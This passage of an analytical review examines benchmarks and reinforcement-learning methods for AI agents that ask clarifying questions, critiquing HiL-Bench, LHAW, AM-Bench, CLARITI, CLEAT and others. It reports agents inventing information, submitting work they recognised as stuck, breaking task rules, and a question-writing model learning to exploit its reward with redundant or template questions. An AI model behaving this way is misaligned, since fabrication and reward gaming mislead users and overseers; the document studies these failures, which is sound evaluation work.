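| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 39% | 43% | 63% | 51% |
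| GPT-5.5 | – | 27% | 69% | 52% | 59% |
| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 15% | 27% | 35% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 32% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

These figures overstate how often agents succeed on a single run, because pass@3 counts the best of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 39.3% of the database tasks by this measure. If every task had the same chance of success in each run, a single run would have succeeded only about 15% of the time. Tasks differ in difficulty, so the real single-run rate is probably higher than 15%, but it is still below 39.3%.

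GPT-5.5 clearly improves on GPT-5.4. Its recall over both halves of the benchmark is 53%, up from 25%, with the same precision of 53%. On the programming tasks, the published rates imply about 4.5 questions per task, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's recall on these tasks exceeds 50%, contrary to the statement in the paper's text that no model's does. It passes more programming tasks than database tasks, while every other model in the table does the reverse.

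A newer version isn't always better at asking for clarification, though. Claude Opus 4.7 finds about as many blockers as Opus 4.6 but is less precise on the database tasks.

Over both halves, GPT-5.5 passes 29% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passes 27%. Scale AI's leaderboard gives a margin of error of about five points either way for Opus 4.7, so the two-point gap is too small to rank one above the other. These results date from spring 2026 and don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

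### How the agents failed

Scale AI also had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failures. The model first sorted them into tool use, reasoning, or "alignment", which here means pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. It then labeled what went wrong.

Acting on wrong beliefs accounted for 76–89% of the GPT models' reasoning failures on the database tasks, and the share changed little when the models could ask questions. In one run, the business notes stated that a column called economic_resilience did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions".

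Claude Opus 4.6 explored at length, using two to five times as many tokens as the other models, but often didn't take the decisive step. Gemini 3.1 Pro stalled similarly when it couldn't ask for clarification. When it could ask, it acted more often, but usually with the wrong parameters.

Scale AI also reports that in 45% of Claude's alignment failures, the model recognized that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Scale AI concludes that Claude can detect uncertainty but doesn't act on it. The evidence for this is thin, because the 45% is 9 of 20 failures, all from runs without the question tool, where Claude could not have asked. With the tool, the judge gave this label to 8 of Claude's 20 alignment failures, 12 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 34 and 11 of Gemini's 35. The differences between the models are small and could easily be due to chance.

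The judge's reliability is uncertain too. Its labels agreed almost perfectly across repeated runs (a score of 0.928, where 1 is perfect), but it could be making the same errors each time. People checked random samples of the labels and refined the definitions until they saw no systematic disagreement, but Scale AI doesn't report how often the judge agreed with people. The judge is also a Claude model, and some of the runs it classified were Claude's.

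Scale AI argues that the flaw lies in the models rather than the tasks, because each model family fails in its own stable way. But in its analysis of the programming tasks, the models' failures look much more alike, which weakens this claim.

### Habits that change with the setting

LHAW's results on models from 2025 also suggest that agents ask questions more often in some settings than in others. The table shows how often each model asked at least one question in a run.

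| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 often asked for clarification on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in most runs on two of them and in almost none on the third. Pu and colleagues ran each benchmark in its own harness, so the kind of work and the harness may both have contributed to this difference.

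On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2's pass@3 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, while Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 79%. Sonnet still had a lot of room to improve. On the 31 variants labeled outcome-critical, it passed 45% without the question tool and 48% with it, though it could pass 96% of the original versions of those tasks.

GPT-5.2's 22-point gain may be overstated. It comes entirely from those 31 variants, and if they were selected partly because GPT-5.2 had failed on them, it would probably have done better on new runs even without asking questions.

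Many of GPT-5.2's questions also seem unnecessary. A language-model judge found over-asking in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

In LHAW, the GPT model asks the most questions, and Claude hardly asks any on the programming tasks. In HiL-Bench, whose programming tasks also come from SWE-Bench Pro, the order is reversed, with Claude Opus 4.6 asking 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.4 asking 1.8. The GPT figures are easier to reconcile, since GPT-5.2 asked about one question per run in LHAW, where each task lacks only one or two pieces of information. The Claude figures are much further apart, at 0.11 questions per run in LHAW and 4.7 in HiL-Bench. The models, prompts and harnesses all differ, so it is unclear which of them caused the change. But a developer shouldn't choose a model because its family has a reputation for asking.

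Changing only the harness can have a large effect. In HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in harnesses that people use at work, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. With default settings, the agents rarely used the built-in question tools. Trinh and colleagues attribute this partly to harnesses that strongly discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started implementing.

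Under these defaults, Codex passed 7% of tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. The same two models had passed 29% and 27% in SWE-agent, which prompts them to ask when they can't resolve something. Trinh and colleagues don't specify which tasks they used, so the comparison is rough, but the drop is large. GPT-5.5 also explored more before asking in Codex than in SWE-agent, where it asked early.

AM-Bench compares agents more systematically, with 20,160 runs covering every pairing of five models and four harnesses. In the NullClaw harness, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with gaps, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three (Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw). Huang and colleagues report that the rates vary more across harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than across models (3.9 points).

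That result depends on NullClaw. The other three harnesses are within 2.2 points of one another, which is less than the typical difference between models. The result is therefore better evidence that a harness can change how often agents ask than that harnesses generally matter more than models.

The effect of the harness also depends on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on tasks with gaps by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

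The ranking of the harnesses depends on whether anyone answers the agents' questions. Codex beat NullClaw by 2.3 points on AM-Bench, which gives no replies, but NullClaw led by 6.4 points when Huang and colleagues estimated the results with answers. Codex was also less consistent across three runs of the tasks with gaps. It succeeded at least once on 36.1% of them, against 28.1% for NullClaw, but NullClaw succeeded in all three runs on 12.1%, against 9.7% for Codex. Agents that guess afresh in each run would produce this kind of pattern, although it could have other causes.

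### What a stronger instruction changes

The largest improvement in HiL-Dynamics came from changing the instructions. Trinh and colleagues told the agents that they must ask questions, that they would fail if they didn't, and that even an answer implied by the code wasn't sufficient. They also supplied a custom question tool, which the agents used more effectively than their built-in ones. Codex's average rose from 0.5 to 4.7 questions, and its pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions with the same instructions and reached 12%. Its best result with any wording was 15%.

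The Codex result shows that GPT-5.5 could find many of the gaps and ask about them precisely enough to get an answer, so a lack of ability does not fully explain its low default score.

It doesn't show that the agent became better at judging when to ask, because an agent that doesn't ask will fail every HiL-Bench task. HiL-Dynamics has no complete requests, so it can't show whether Codex would ask just as much when nothing was missing.

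In Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents either a complete GitHub issue or a vague summary of one, along with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, the moderate one told it to check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding, and the strong one said that asking was critical to success. Each cell shows how often the agent asked about vague issues, then how often it asked about complete ones.

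| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

With the strong instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more about vague issues and less about complete ones. Llama 3.1 began asking about nearly everything. DeepSeek-V2 asked less as the encouragement increased, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. A benchmark with only vague issues would rank Llama 3.1, at 94%, above Sonnet 4, at 82%.

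Claude Sonnet 3.5 is harder to assess because the strong instruction raised the share of vague issues it asked about from 19% to 90%, but also made it ask about 36% of the complete ones. If one request in ten were vague, Sonnet 3.5 would ask about 90 vague requests and 324 complete ones out of every 1,000, so only 22% of its interruptions would be justified. Sonnet 4 would ask about 82 vague requests and 27 complete ones, so 75% would be justified.

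These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test was easy in one respect, because the summaries are much shorter and vaguer than the original issues. But it was also harsh, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that spent four turns reading code before it asked would count as not asking.

An instruction can also make an agent ask less. In LHAW, the note about a busy executive cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions by a third. Pu and colleagues also report that the agent asked 0.99 questions per run on the outcome-critical variants when the prompt said that the user was waiting to answer. With the busy-executive note, it asked 0.22 per run on the benign variants, where agents had managed without the missing information.

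These rates and the total number of questions show that the agent was somewhat selective under both prompts. With the waiting user, it asked 0.99 questions per run on the outcome-critical variants and about 0.78 on the others. With the busy executive, it asked about 0.46 on the outcome-critical and divergent variants together and 0.22 on the benign ones. The groups don't match exactly, but the note seems to have removed a larger share of the questions the agent didn't need to ask than of those it did. This is some of the better evidence that a 2025 model could weigh the need for a question against the trouble of asking it.

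### Which gaps prompt a question

AM-Bench's results suggest that agents ask mainly when they don't know what to produce. By the method used earlier for missing constraints, the published gains imply that agents asked in roughly a third of runs with a missing goal, around 13% of those with missing context, around 9% of those with an ambiguous goal or ambiguous context, and only about 4% of those with missing or ambiguous constraints. These estimates are rough because they assume that runs with a question would have failed without an answer and done about as well as average with one.

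An agent can finish a task without knowing the rules, but if it doesn't know the goal, it can't get far without asking. This fits the results, in which unclear constraints hardly affected completion but sharply lowered compliance. Huang and colleagues advise users to state permitted operations and data access first, because agents rarely ask about them.

The low rate for missing constraints partly reflects the benchmark's design, since some of those tasks give the agent no reason to suspect a rule. The ambiguous versions are better evidence because they mention a restriction but leave its scope unclear, so a careful agent has a reason to ask.

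On tasks with ambiguous constraints, DeepSeek V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because more of its completed runs broke a rule. A test that checked only whether the work was finished would have ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash higher.

Under the ask-or-guess rule, an agent should be more willing to ask when a wrong guess would do more damage. AM-Bench can't test this directly, because goals and constraints differ both in how easy they are to notice and in what happens when the agent gets them wrong. The busy-executive experiment varied how much trouble it was to ask, but not how much damage a wrong guess would do. Huang and colleagues also discuss UnderSpecBench, which *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and others, 2026) introduced. It comes closer to testing the rule because it uses instructions for running and deploying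 software, where a mistake can affect a live system. It varies how clear the user's intent is, how certain the target is and how far the action may reach, and it counts actions on the wrong target or outside the permitted scope.

Such counts show whether agents stay within bounds. To show that agents respond to the potential damage itself, a designer would have to change only the consequence and keep the missing information and its wording the same. For example, an agent might have to choose between two databases with similar names, once when the command only reads data and once when it deletes data. An agent that asked equally often in both cases would be ignoring the difference in potential damage.

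### Questions that miss the gap

PersonaCUABench tested some of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A simulated user restates each task in its own words and may leave something out, so the gaps are less deliberate than those in the other benchmarks.

Averaged over nine models, agents met 69% of the requirements when they received the original instructions and 44% when a simulated user made the request. They asked 609 questions, or about one for every five runs. According to Li and colleagues, only 24% of these questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

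The other 76% may still have been useful. A user may have mentioned a requirement so vaguely that it made sense to ask about it, and a cautious user may want the agent to ask for confirmation before sending an offer. The figure therefore isn't comparable with HiL-Bench's question precision, but it does suggest that agents often ask about something other than what is missing.

Li and colleagues also looked for the cause of each loss in the 1,230 runs that scored below the same model's run on the original instructions.

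| Main cause | Share of these runs |
|---|---|
| The agent worked on what the user mentioned but got at least one requirement wrong | 59.9% |
| The user never mentioned the requirements that the agent missed | 17.1% |
| The user asked for a draft or a review first, so the agent stopped before the final step | 11.2% |
| The agent stopped before the final step for its own reasons | 9.7% |
| The agent ignored a requirement that the user mentioned | 2.1% |

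Better questions about omitted requirements would mainly help with the 17.1%. That share was 22.9% for the simulated older adults and 6.2% for the experts, who omitted less. Some of the 59.9% may come from vague wording that a question could have cleared up, but much of it is probably ordinary errors in long website tasks.

This may explain why forcing agents to ask didn't help. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the simulated users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. The agent could satisfy the rule with a question that wasn't about the missing information. Together with the Codex result, this suggests that requiring questions works best when each request has several gaps that only the user can fill.

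### Asking everything before the work starts

*SWE-Clar* (Jialei Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 software projects adapted from jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. The agent has to build new software from an incomplete request, and it must ask all its questions before it starts coding.

A language model plays the client, and a second model checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent receives it. This check should prevent many of the wrong answers that spoiled runs in PersonaCUABench.

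When the agent has finished asking, the benchmark copies the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent builds the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. GPT-5.6 Luna also grades these responses against reference answers, giving half credit to responses that are partly correct. Because the runs are separate, the questions in the second can't give the agent hints about what to build in the first.

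GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% and scored 84.0%, and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60% and scored 84.3%. With 100 tasks, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. The weakest of the nine models passed 39%.

Current models can learn most of what a client wants if they have to ask first and the client answers well. Li and colleagues found that models with better answers also built better software (a correlation of 0.89). Understanding may not be the reason, since a stronger model would probably do better at both.

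The results are also weak evidence of whether an agent can tell when to ask, because the instructions require the agent to clarify details such as how to run the software, every request is incomplete, and neither score penalizes needless questions.

Real projects don't always fit this format either. In the client conversations behind the tasks, some requirements missing from the first request came up later. On average, 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation and the other 31% after that, when an agent that had to stop asking early might already be coding.

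### How much of the loss agents recover

In nearly every comparison where agents get answers to their questions, they recover some but not all of the performance they lose to missing information, and the amount varies widely. On LHAW's MCP-Atlas tasks, average pass@3 across five models was 96% with full information, 44% with information missing and no way to ask, and 73% with information missing and a simulated user to ask. Asking therefore recovered 29 of the 52 points lost, or 56%. In HiL-Bench, where agents pass almost no tasks without asking, the first four models recovered 6% to 43% of their full-information success on the database tasks and 2% to 14% on the programming tasks.

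Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al.) required agents to ask questions in one experiment, so that experiment measures only whether they ask useful questions and use the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full information, and Llama 3.1 reached 54%. Agents also solved some of the vague issues without asking, so the answers don't account for all of this success.

Getting an answer didn't always change what an agent did. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer and then searched the project for them anyway. It solved 52% of the issues where it got file locations and 55% of the others. It asked about six questions per issue, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 4, which read the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there.

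The number of gaps seems an obvious reason for the difference between LHAW and HiL-Bench, since an LHAW task has one or two gaps and a HiL-Bench task has three to five.

But in LHAW, a second missing piece of information did little harm once agents could ask. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 74% of the MCP-Atlas variants with one missing piece and 81% of those with two. GPT-5.2 passed 68% and 77%. Of the five models Pu and colleagues tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse with two. These differences may be noise, because the groups are small, with 38 and 62 variants. But the same pattern would appear if the simulated user supplied all the missing information in reply to one question. HiL-Bench's tool never does that, because it answers one blocker at a time and rejects broad questions. An agent could therefore ask the same questions on both benchmarks and do well on LHAW but badly on HiL-Bench.

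## Training agents on the score

Developers can also train an agent to raise its score for asking questions, which helps test whether the score is a good measure. If training on database tasks also improves the agent's questions about software, the score probably reflects a general skill. If the agent learns to raise its score by asking useless questions, the score has a flaw. Ordinary testing could miss that flaw because agents that weren't trained on the score were never rewarded for exploiting it.

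The experiments in this section use reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a formula gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the choices made in high-reward attempts more likely.

### HiL-Bench's experiment

Scale AI trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks and tested it on 30 others. It did this separately for the database and programming tasks, then also tested each trained model on the other domain.

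Ask-F1, which combines question precision and blocker recall, is hard to train on directly because it gives one number at the end of a run and doesn't show which questions helped. Scale AI's reward instead gives the agent 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker and subtracts 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one about a resolved blocker. At the end of the run, the agent also receives a reward equal to the share of the task's blockers it found, but nothing extra for passing the task.

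Scale AI reports that precision and recall rose on the held-out tasks in both domains, and that pass@3 rose too. Models trained in one domain also improved in the other, though by less.

The rise in pass@3 is useful evidence because the reward didn't include pass@3. A model could have earned the full reward by collecting answers without using them.

The test sets are small, however. With 30 tasks, a pass rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Scale AI also infers from Ask-F1 and pass@3 rising together that help-seeking governs success, but it has only four comparisons to support this (two models, each tested in two domains).

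### What the reward favors

Scale AI says its reward preserves the objective of Ask-F1. The table shows a test of this claim on a task with four blockers, assuming that each successful question reveals a different one.

| Questions that find a blocker | Wasted questions | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | −0.4 | 0 |

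The agent in the second row earns 4 × 0.3 − 8 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4, and the agent in the third earns 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1, although the third-row agent has the higher Ask-F1. A perfect agent comes first on both measures, but the reward, which is meant to stand in for Ask-F1, can rank imperfect agents in the opposite order.

The reason is that finding a blocker earns 0.3 plus a quarter of the final term, or 0.55 in total, while a wasted question loses only 0.1. Missing a blocker is therefore as bad as wasting 5.5 questions, whereas Ask-F1 treats the two mistakes as equal. If a question has a chance p of finding a new blocker, it raises the expected reward when

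p × 0.55 > (1 − p) × 0.1

which is true when p is above about 15%, well below the one-in-three chance needed to raise an Ask-F1 of 0.67.

For a benchmark like HiL-Bench, the reward may rank the agents better than Ask-F1 does, because only the agent that finds all four blockers can pass. The weighted version of Ask-F1 would give the same ranking if it counted a missed blocker as 5.5 wasted questions, scoring the agent with twelve questions 0.76 and the agent with two 0.54. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from a reward that strongly favors recall, but not that Ask-F1 itself is a good training target. Precision and recall both rose for Scale AI's model, though another model might trade precision for recall.

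Scale AI also adds a gate that sets the final term to zero if the agent finds no blockers. The gate is meant to stop the agent from learning never to ask, but it has no effect because the share of blockers found is already zero in that case. An agent that never asks gets a reward of 0, and one that asks only bad questions gets a negative reward. If fewer than about 15% of an untrained agent's questions found a blocker, training on this reward could teach it not to ask.

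### What the model may have learned

Scale AI calls the transfer between domains its strongest evidence that help-seeking is a general skill. It concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve and act on it.

The transfer counts against the explanation that the model memorized which database terms tend to lack definitions. But the two domains use the same question tool, the same model decides whether a question is relevant, and every task has three to five blockers. A model could therefore do better in both by learning to ask several narrow questions, one at a time, before submitting anything.

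That habit wouldn't be enough, since a question has to identify a real gap to earn the 0.3. However, the untrained model may already have noticed many gaps without asking about them, as Codex seems to have done before a stronger instruction raised its pass rate. Scale AI compares its trained models with the untrained one, so the experiment can't show whether training made them better at detecting gaps or more willing to ask about them. Running the untrained model with a stronger instruction would help separate the two effects.

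The model that matches questions to blockers is another possible weakness. It agreed well with people on the questions that ordinary agents asked, but training rewards any wording the model accepts, including wording that a person would find too vague. After training, people should check a new sample of accepted questions.

### Rewarding questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a version of Qwen3 8B, to write questions for a coding agent. CLARITI reads a GitHub issue with information missing and writes all its questions at once. GPT-5 answers them from the full issue, and another model then does the programming, so differences in the results come from the questions.

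Rewarding CLARITI for the agent's success would require a full programming run, with up to 30 steps, for every set of questions it tried. Its reward is instead the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *Non-redundancy* is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
- *Diversity* is the share that aren't too similar to other questions, including questions about other issues.
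- *Answerability* is the share that the full issue answers, as a stand-in for what a user would know.
- *Relevance* is higher for questions about the kinds of information that seem to matter most to the agent's success. Error information has the highest weight, at 0.34.

A language model applies these checks in order. If a set of questions fails one, it earns nothing and isn't judged on the rest. The order matters because some of the scores are easy to exploit. If an issue says that a build fails with exit code 1, the question "What exit code does the build return?" is certainly answerable. Without the redundancy check, the module learned to ask questions like this. It also tended to settle on templates that score well on any issue, such as a request for version numbers.

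The table gives the results on 250 issues. In the two rows without a check, training left that part of the reward out.

| Who writes the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue | Answerability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 0.339 | 0.576 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 0.369 | 0.580 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 0.373 | 0.622 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 | 0.382 | 0.583 |
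| CLARITI without the answerability check | 24.4% | 2.5 | 0.341 | 0.613 |
| CLARITI without the relevance weights | 32.0% | 2.2 | 0.390 | 0.596 |
| Nobody, but the agent gets the full issue | 41.6% | – | – | – |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, so the two performed about equally, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It recovered 75% of the points lost to missing information (14.4 of 19.2).

For example, in an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, GPT-5 asked whether the generated file contained explicit spaces or flexible spacing that the typesetting program inserts. Few people who report such a bug would know. CLARITI instead asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, a short example and the software versions.

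Even so, the full issue contained answers to only 37% of CLARITI's questions, or about one useful answer per issue. That is no better than GPT-5's rate, so CLARITI saves the user time mainly by asking fewer questions.

The reward also has the opposite weakness to Scale AI's, because it doesn't fall when the module misses a gap. All four scores are averages over the questions asked, so one excellent question could earn the maximum on an issue that needs four. The module's results before reinforcement learning come close to showing this. Its questions score slightly higher than GPT-5's on answerability and relevance, but it asks only 1.5 per issue, and the agent solves 24.2% of the issues, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.

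Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent's performance, because leaving out the answerability check cut success to 24.4%. The table gives a reason to doubt this, since the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with GPT-5 nano's questions, which were just as hard to answer.

The relevance weights are uncertain too. They come from an analysis of 700 runs in which the margins of error for the different kinds of information overlap. The paper justifies the weights by saying that users most often omit the expected behavior, in 65% of vague issues, even though error information matters more. But its table gives 65% for error information and 33% for expected behavior. If the table is right, users most often omit the most valuable information, and the weights correct less than the paper claims. They may still help, since success was lower without them.

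### Training with a limit on questions

A designer can also limit the number of questions instead of penalizing bad ones. M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to help people describe images. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. In training, the model asked exactly as many questions as there were hidden details. It then wrote a description, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that the description included.

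On 78 test images with a user who answered every question, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, compared with 27.7% for the untrained model. When neither could ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained model 14.8%, so the improvement didn't come from better guessing. Scale AI doesn't report this check for its trained model.

A limit on the number of questions gives the assistant a reason to put more into each one. Across the training variants and types of simulated user, trained assistants' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. M R and colleagues checked whether the assistant was exploiting the simulated user, which was supposed to give one detail at a time. Only 1% of the details the simulated user revealed were ones the assistant hadn't asked about in some way, but 31% of the simulated user's answers revealed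 two or more hidden details. The check didn't include the untrained model, so we can't tell from it how much training contributed to these multi-detail answers.

M R and colleagues also trained a version of the assistant with an impatient user, who could stop answering at any point. They expected this to teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first, but it didn't help. In tests with impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the version trained with a patient user.

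Neither version had practiced deciding when to stop, and learning what to ask evidently didn't teach them how many questions to ask. When M R and colleagues let them choose when to stop, with a limit of two questions per hidden detail, they usually stopped too soon. With a patient user, the version trained with patient users asked 1.9 fewer questions than there were hidden details, and the other asked 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the test conditions.

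The study then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people, who each tried to recreate photographs by describing them. The assistant kept asking questions until the person stopped or had answered 15. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per image, compared with 4.9 with the untrained model, and their final images were closer to the photographs. They also finished in about 7 minutes instead of 9, although they and the assistant exchanged more words (267 compared with 195).

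This is the best evidence here that training with simulated users can help real ones. The lower number of questions is harder to interpret because the people decided when to stop. They may have felt they had said enough or grown tired of long questions. A benchmark that counts only questions would score both cases the same.

### Learning what a question is worth

CLEAT rewards results instead of question quality. Huang and colleagues define the value of a question as

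value = expected result if the agent asks now − expected result if it carries on as it would have

An agent that continues without asking may still ask something later. Asking now therefore has little value if the agent would have succeeded anyway or would have asked the same question two steps later.

The training program estimates this value by copying the same conversation, with the same hidden user goal, into five runs. The agent carries on without asking in two runs and first asks the question that currently looks best in two others. It asks a different question in the fifth, so that training also covers questions that may be better than they currently look. The program then compares the average results with and without the best-looking question. If one of the two runs without it succeeds and both runs with it succeed, the estimated value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

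Such an estimate is very noisy. If the question were useless and every run had a 50% chance of success, the estimate would still be 0.5 or higher 31% of the time. CLEAT therefore trains a small predictor, called the controller, on many such comparisons. The agent learns from the same runs. After training, the controller has the agent ask its highest-rated question whenever the predicted value is above zero.

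As an agent learns, asking a question becomes more valuable if the agent gets better at using answers and less valuable if it gets better at working without them. Scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points in tests where the controller stopped updating while the agent kept learning. A fixed reward of 0.3 per blocker can't reflect these changes in value. That limitation matters little on HiL-Bench, where only a person has the answers, but it would matter for missing information that a better agent could work out on its own.

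Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with the untrained Qwen3-4B model, several prompting methods and other ways of training the same model. CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a set of travel-planning tasks it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for training on example conversations, 43.8% for rewarding information gain and 42.3% for GRPO, a standard method that rewards only the final result. Some of its other leads are too small to mean much. On one set of customer-service tasks, CLEAT scored 24.9% and GRPO 24.2%, but scores varied by two or three points between training runs.

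Another experiment supports the distinction between information and value. When Huang and colleagues used information gain instead of predicted value to choose which questions to try in training, the agent did worse in all six settings. In two of them it did worse than with no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns that the agent needed for the work.

CLEAT's main practical limit is that it needs a simulated user rather than a real one, because it must restart a conversation from the same point several times with the same user goal.

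### Can an agent learn restraint from tasks that all have gaps?

Every task in Scale AI's experiment has at least three blockers, every CLARITI training issue lacks information, and every image request in M R and colleagues' study has at least one hidden detail. Agents trained on these examples can learn that some questions are better than others, but they can't learn to recognize a request that needs no questions.

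CLARITI once asked no questions about an issue where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 nano only redundant ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest this was a side effect of penalizing poor questions. The issue lacked information, so the example doesn't show that CLARITI would recognize a complete one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave complete issues only to the coding agent, to measure how well it could do with full information.

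CLEAT is the exception, because IN3, one of its benchmarks, includes complete instructions. A model trained on example conversations decided correctly whether to ask 77% of the time, compared with 84% for CLEAT, but GRPO stayed at the untrained model's 66%. So including complete requests may not be enough if the reward depends only on the result, because a needless question rarely spoils the answer and so rarely lowers the reward. CLEAT doesn't penalize questions unless the benchmark sets a penalty, so a developer who wants to protect the user's time would have to add one.

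Scale AI's reward already penalizes questions that don't find a blocker, and it could work on complete tasks if the designer set the final term to zero there. On those tasks, silence would earn 0 and each question would lose 0.1. Suppose an agent asks one question on every task, and the question finds a blocker 60% of the time on a task with four blockers. If half the tasks are complete, the question succeeds 30% of the time overall, and the agent earns an average of 0.3 × 0.55 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.095 per task, which is still better than never asking. If nine tasks in ten are complete, asking every time loses about 0.06 per task, and the agent can do better than never asking only by learning which tasks are incomplete.

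An agent could learn to tell complete requests from incomplete ones by something irrelevant, such as their length. To prevent this, the designer could train on matched versions of each task, one complete and one with gaps, that are similar in length and style. Testing the agent on gaps made by a different method would then show whether it had learned to recognize missing information or only the traces left by the method used in training.
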